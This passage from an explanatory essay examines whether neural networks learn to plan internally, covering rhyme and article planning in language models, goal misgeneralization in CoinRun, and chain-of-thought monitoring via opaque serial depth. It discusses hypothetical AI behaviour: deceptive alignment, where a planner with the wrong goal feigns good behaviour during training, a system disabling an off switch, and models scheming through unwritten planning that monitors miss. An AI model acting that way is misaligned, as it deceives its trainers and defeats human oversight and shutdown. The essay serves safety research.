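Leela also estimates the chance of winning from any position. Sandmann and colleagues had it rate the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the correct move higher. A program that chose between the two moves by this score would have played the correct one. In these positions, Leela lacks the fourth mark of plan search, because the score doesn't decide the move. Evidence that a network contains a planning mechanism is therefore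 not enough to predict its behaviour.

### Rhymes and articles

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may select a later word before writing the words that lead to it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained features (patterns that stand for particular ideas) for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the feature for a different word, the model often wrote a line that led up to that word.

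This is clear evidence of use, and also of redirection if the last word counts as the line's goal. The evidence for comparison is weaker. Two candidate words were active, but this doesn't show that the model worked out how the line would read with each and picked the better one.

#### Planning grows with size

Hanna and Ameisen based a stricter definition of planning on this kind of experiment. Under their definition, a model plans only if it represents a later word, this representation causes it to write that word (*forward planning*), and the representation also shapes the words in between so that they fit (*backward planning*).

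One study tested five Qwen-3 models, which are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model has to work out "accountant" in advance to choose "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

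Inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word that were active before the models wrote the article. Removing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and making them five times as strong greatly improved results in the cases that had gone wrong. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", which the models wrote by default. Attempts to redirect a model towards a planned word by strengthening that word's features mostly failed; the model often wrote the word but seldom put an article before it.

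Longer plans were rare. In rhyming couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but it wrote most of the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with another, the larger models rhymed with the new sound up to about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words had. The models therefore showed forward planning with almost no backward planning. The main exceptions were short phrases, such as "in the night", for which the model sometimes prepared a few words ahead.

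Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary language-model training does little to encourage planning. Suppose the training text contains "an accountant" and the model wrongly predicts "a". The training procedure gives it the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning on its own text, the model would have to continue from "a". They expect that kind of training to encourage planning more, though their experiments did not test this.

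#### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that a probe can decode information from a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. They tested 14 open models from three families, Qwen-3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters, on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, before the second line began. The signal generally grew stronger with model size, but these results alone don't show that large models use it to plan their rhymes.

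Ma and Rui then used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". If a model relies on a rhyme stored at the line break, copying the activations for "fear" to that position should make the model rhyme with "fear".

| Model | Follows the new rhyme after patching at the line break | Follows the new rhyme after patching at the last word |
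|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 27 billion parameters | 67% | 85% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 2% | 75% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme stored at the line break. None of the other 13 models followed the new rhyme more than 7% of the time. The information was present at the line break in those models too, but they used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. In Gemma, most of the effect passed through just five of the components that move information between tokens.

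Size alone can't explain this, because the largest Llama model is more than twice as big as the Gemma model but showed almost no effect. Ma and Rui don't know what makes Gemma different. They used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough. They measured whether the rhyme changed but not whether the rest of the line led up to it, so they showed forward planning in Gemma but not backward planning.

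### How far the evidence reaches

| Network | Decoding | Use | Comparison | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Yes | Yes | Suggested by individual levels | New routes, but the same goal |
| Leela chess network | Yes, weakly by the seventh move | Yes, in difficult puzzles | Some evidence, with two lines | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | Yes | Yes | Two candidate words active | Yes, for the last word of a line |
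| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Seldom |
| Qwen-3 14B, rhymes | Yes | Yes, but mostly for the rhyme itself | Not tested | The rhyme changes, but the line rarely prepares for it |
| Gemma-3 27B, rhymes | Yes | Yes, for the rhyme itself | Not tested | The rhyme changes; preparation not tested |
| Largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models, at the line break | Yes | Almost none | Not tested | No |

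A network may therefore look ahead even if its developers didn't program it to. The Sokoban agent comes closest to full plan search, and it learned to plan from reward alone. But no experiment has yet shown a network that compares several complete plans by a common score and reliably acts on the highest-scoring one. The language models usually prepared for a single word, which is far simpler than planning to take over a power grid.

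These language models were also much less capable than the strongest ones in use by late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and none of the open models had more than 70 billion parameters. Research on larger models is slow partly because the most detailed methods are expensive. Hanna and Ameisen relied on separate, already trained networks that translate each layer's activations into readable features, and few such networks are available for large open models. Outside researchers usually can't examine the activations of commercial models.

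Larger models may well plan more. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, and companies now use more of the kind of training that Hanna and Ameisen expect to encourage it. But a model that reasons in writing has less need to fit a whole plan into its activations, because it can work out one step, write it down and read it again. This also lets it do more computation than it can for a single token. R1-Zero learned to try out alternatives in writing. A frontier model may therefore plan partly in its text and partly in its activations, and experiments on a single rhyme would miss most of that planning.

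## Whether learned planning brings back the same dangers

A developer who leaves search out of the program may still end up with a network that plans. How much this matters depends on which dangers of explicit search it brings back. Those dangers were that a search picks out plans its scorer overrates, that taking power helps achieve almost any goal, and that people can't understand the plans that score best. None of the arguments for these dangers depends on a programmer having written the search.

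### The old dangers inside a network

A network that compares options by an internal estimate will tend to overrate the option it picks, just as a programmed search does. Rohin Shah gave an example while discussing Turner's essays. An AI that values diamonds runs many factories and finds a way to save energy that leaves impurities in the stones. At that scale even a saving of 0.001% is worth having, so the AI must decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Shah argued that by looking for efficient methods, the AI is in effect also looking for errors in its own concept of a diamond.

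Turner's distinction between valuing diamonds and aiming at high ratings matters wherever the AI can discover its mistake. In borderline cases, though, the AI can check a stone only against its own concept of a diamond, so it could unknowingly approve stones that its makers would reject.

Training might also produce a planner that aims at ratings, even if nobody designed one. Turner doesn't expect this, but Byrnes expects something close to it. He thinks that if a supervisor's smile triggers the reward, an AI is more likely to end up wanting the smile than wanting to be kind, because the smile is easier to learn, comes closer in time to the reward and accompanies it more reliably. Both predictions rest on argument rather than experiment.

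The danger of power-seeking is almost the same with learned planning. In the warehouse example, disabling the switch scored higher than leaving it alone, and a network that had learned to compare plans by their chance of success would rank the two plans in the same order. Its predictions would have to account for the switch, which is likely for a model trained on human text. It would also have to plan far enough ahead. If the staff would turn the system off at the tenth step and the network plans only three steps ahead, disabling the switch only adds a risk of delay, so it scores lower.

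Learned planning makes the third danger worse. In the SmartVault, people couldn't follow the winning sequence of actions, but the program did output it as a list, with a predicted video and a score. A network that plans internally doesn't have to output any of these. Its owners see one action at a time and may not know there is a plan to inspect.

### A goal that nobody wrote

Learned planning also adds a danger of its own, because nobody chose the scorer, and it may differ from what the trainers rewarded.

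An experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how this can happen. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In training, going right had always led to the coin, and the agents had learned to go right, which was easier than learning to reach the coin.

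The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. In training, pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape had earned the same reward.

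A third game shows how gathering resources can become a goal in itself. The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them wasted time.

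Nobody has shown that these agents plan. They were ordinary feedforward networks, which pass each image of the game through their layers once and output an action. So a network can acquire the wrong goal without planning, and preventing learned planning would not prevent wrong goals. But planning could make a wrong goal more harmful. Hubinger and colleagues expect a planner's behaviour to follow its internal objective more reliably when conditions change, because it works out its actions from that objective each time, while a set of habits is more likely to stop working.

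CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin through continued training on the changed levels, without any information about rewards there. The first two remedies require developers to guess which features that appear together in training will later appear separately. This is easy with a coin and a wall, but much harder for an assistant that does thousands of kinds of work. In one of the mazes, where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

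More varied training levels might not help at all with a very capable planner. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible case they call deceptive alignment, in which a planner with the wrong goal understands enough about its training to behave as though it had the right one. It would do well in every training level, however varied, because doing well would serve its own goal.

### Reasons to expect a milder problem

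The networks in which researchers have found learned planning so far look only a few steps ahead and seem to consider only a few options. Like Leela's chess network, they may also not act on the plans they find. If a network follows habit instead of its plan half the time, it will be less effective at pursuing any goal.

A network may also have no single goal. The agents in CoinRun had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward during training, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. Turner expects something similar in more capable systems, whose shards could also restrain one another. He imagines a kind man who becomes violent whenever he enters a certain holiday home. If the man knows this and isn't already there, his other values will lead him to stay away.

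Considering only a few candidate plans gives limited reassurance because, as Shah pointed out, it also matters where those plans came from. In the earlier model, where 1% of plans are harmful but more effective than the rest, a system that takes the most effective of three does harm about 2.6% of the time. But suppose training has rewarded harmful plans, so that they make up 20% of those the network generates. The most effective of three is then harmful about 43% of the time. Reinforcement learning changes this share because it makes plans that earned reward more likely to come up again.

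Wei Dai raised a different problem with counting candidates. Each person considers only a few ideas at a time, but a society considers a great many, and some of them turn out to be dangerous ideologies that spread. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, in which case the few candidates it considers at any one moment would be a poor guide to the total. Dai's comparison fits a widely used model well, because its copies could make millions of three-way choices a day.

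Most of these reasons are about small networks playing games, so they may not apply to larger models. The exception is Turner's, which is about how values work in any mind. It assumes that most of the AI's values are good, but CoinRun shows that training an AI toward the right goal doesn't ensure good values.

### Search that people can read

These differences suggest that banning explicit search could make matters worse. Suppose a company runs a program that has a model write 16 plans and keeps the one with the best score. An engineer can record all 16 plans and their scores, cut the number to four, or replace the scorer, and an inspector can check the changes. If the company removes the program and trains the model harder until it performs just as well, the comparison of plans may move into the network. Engineers would then have to find it there before they could limit it. Researchers have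 found it in the Sokoban agent, but nobody has done anything comparable for an agent that runs a company's purchasing.

This argument has limits. The scorer in an explicit search is usually a trained network too, so engineers can see where it is and what it outputs without understanding what it responds to. The model that writes the candidates may also plan internally, in which case the system has both kinds of search. The comparison also assumes equal performance, but a developer who accepts a weaker product can give up search without moving it into the model.

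Hubinger and colleagues mention a design in which programmers write a readable search procedure and the network supplies only the objective. This would at least give people one known place to look for the goal. Nobody has established that a capable network would keep to that role.

#### Changing the target

If researchers could find a learned search, they might not need to remove it. John Wentworth has proposed changing its target instead. Researchers would look inside the network for its own concept of what people want, such as the user's intentions, then find the search process and connect it to that concept. If this worked, the gap between the goal people trained for and the goal the network learned would no longer matter, because people would set the goal directly.

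The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the right target and that researchers can redirect its search to that target. Wentworth expects that they would have to do this repeatedly during training, before a half-formed planner with the wrong goal became dangerous. They would still have to choose a good target, and he would not trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong choice could be fatal. He adds that a network without a search that can be redirected may not be very dangerous.

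Critics in the comments doubted that much of a network's skill would transfer to a new goal, because the habits it uses to come up with good plans would have developed for the old one, like Stockfish's methods for judging who is winning.

Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also gave the example of a colleague who, over a couple of years, planned how to house 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and resolve neighbours' complaints about a party, all at other people's request. One critic still doubted that anybody could redirect an adult human in this way, even with full access to the brain, and expected AI systems to be more closely fitted to their training than Wentworth supposed.

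Experiments so far fall well short of testing whether learned planning brings back the same dangers. Researchers have changed the Sokoban agent's route but not its goal. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards chosen words while the models wrote ordinary prose. The models sometimes prepared for the word as well as writing it, and the larger models did this more. If that trend continues, search might become easier to redirect as models grow, but the experiment only tested the very small goal of writing a chosen word.

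### Whether training could prevent it

Developers might instead try to keep networks from learning to plan. The simplest way is to narrow the task. Hubinger and colleagues point out that fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training on it does not favour planning. They suggest that developers could build many specialized services that together do what a general system would. But customers want a single assistant that can handle unfamiliar requests, and Hubinger and colleagues expect such variety to favour search. Somebody would also have to coordinate the services, which may require planning.

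Another way is to shorten the training horizon, as MONA does, though the network then misses good long-term moves that an overseer doesn't recognize. A network trained this way can still compare plans before it acts, and nobody has checked whether it plans less.

A developer could also allow the network less computation for each output. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on running time would lead training to prepare rules in advance instead of leaving the network to search. They also conjecture, though they call this speculative, that the smallest circuit able to solve a problem can never be an optimizer. They think memory between steps makes learned search more likely, since a network can store partial results and continue later. The Sokoban agent, which has an internal state, is consistent with this. But Leela's chess network looks ahead without any such memory, and a computation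 limit strict enough to stop that would probably make the network play much worse.

Using less reinforcement learning would probably reduce capability the most at present, given how much reinforcement learning improved R1-Zero's mathematics. It also would not rule out planning, since a network may learn to plan by imitating people.

The most direct method is to penalize planning whenever a detector finds it. But the features that Hanna and Ameisen linked to planning seem to represent a particular word, whether or not the model is planning. A penalty on the feature for "accountant" would therefore discourage the model from representing that word at all. The same features turned up in models that usually chose the wrong article ("a" or "an"), so their presence is a poor measure of how well a model plans. Even with a better detector, a network could lower the penalty either by planning less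 or by planning in a form that the detector misses, and training would reward both equally.

Apart from the MONA results, almost all of this is theory. No published experiment has trained two otherwise similar networks, one with such a measure and one without, and shown that the first plans less while performing about as well.

### How much written reasoning reveals

If developers can't prevent learned planning, they may still be able to read some of it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains why language models tend to reason in writing. A model computes each token in a limited number of rounds, each using the results of the one before, so longer reasoning has to go through the text. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation it can do without writing down a readable step.

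Depth measures how many steps must happen one after another, not the total amount of work. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 rounds, while adding them in pairs simultaneously takes ten. Similarly, a network could compare many short plans side by side with little depth, but it needs a great deal of depth to work out a plan of 1,000 steps that each depend on the last. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (November 2026) argues that a model can consider many harmful strategies in parallel, but may at some stage have to develop and revise one, which is the part monitors have the best chance of seeing. The paper adds that models can do some bad things without much hidden reasoning.

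Written reasoning is therefore best at revealing long, complicated plans, which are the ones people fear most. This holds only while models are built mostly as they are now. If a model can pass unreadable states from one step to the next, or keep an unreadable long-term memory, it can reason at length without writing anything down. For this reason, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* counts unreadable long-term memory towards a model's depth, and recommends that companies track that depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind have calculated upper limits on the depth of the company's Gemma 3 models and released a tool that does the same for other networks. They also found that models which use only some of their parts for each token probably have less depth than those which use all of them.

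These limits show how much a model could hide, but not how it uses that capacity. A model with little depth may still write down reasons other than the ones it acted on, at least for decisions simple enough to make without writing. Hanna and Ameisen study unwritten planning partly because a model could use it to scheme without alerting anyone who reads its text. The planning they have found so far is much too short for an elaborate scheme.

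### How the conditions depend on each other

Christiano's conditions all depend on how effective planning is, so they aren't separate chances for the proposal to succeed. The argument about variety from Hubinger and colleagues shows the connection. Suppose again that building an optimizer inside a network uses up 500 bits of what training can do. Building it is worthwhile once the number of kinds of situation exceeds 500 divided by the bits that the optimizer adds each time it runs. If it adds one bit, the network has to face more than 500 kinds of situation before planning is worth learning. If it adds 20, the threshold is 25, and if it adds 100, the threshold is five, so the more useful planning is, the less varied training has to be to produce it.

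The more useful planning is, the more developers give up by abstaining from it and the more likely networks are to learn it, so the two conditions tend to hold together or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that planning is very effective. If it is, developers have a 20% chance of abstaining and networks have a 20% chance of not learning to plan. If it isn't, both chances are 90%. Suppose also that the two are independent within each case. Each condition then has a 55% chance overall, and both hold 42.5% of the time. But 40.5 of those 42.5 percentage points come from the case in which planning is not very effective. The condition about learned planning hardly matters in that case, because training is unlikely to produce a planner and a planner would add little if it did. Where planning is very effective, both conditions hold only 4% of the time.
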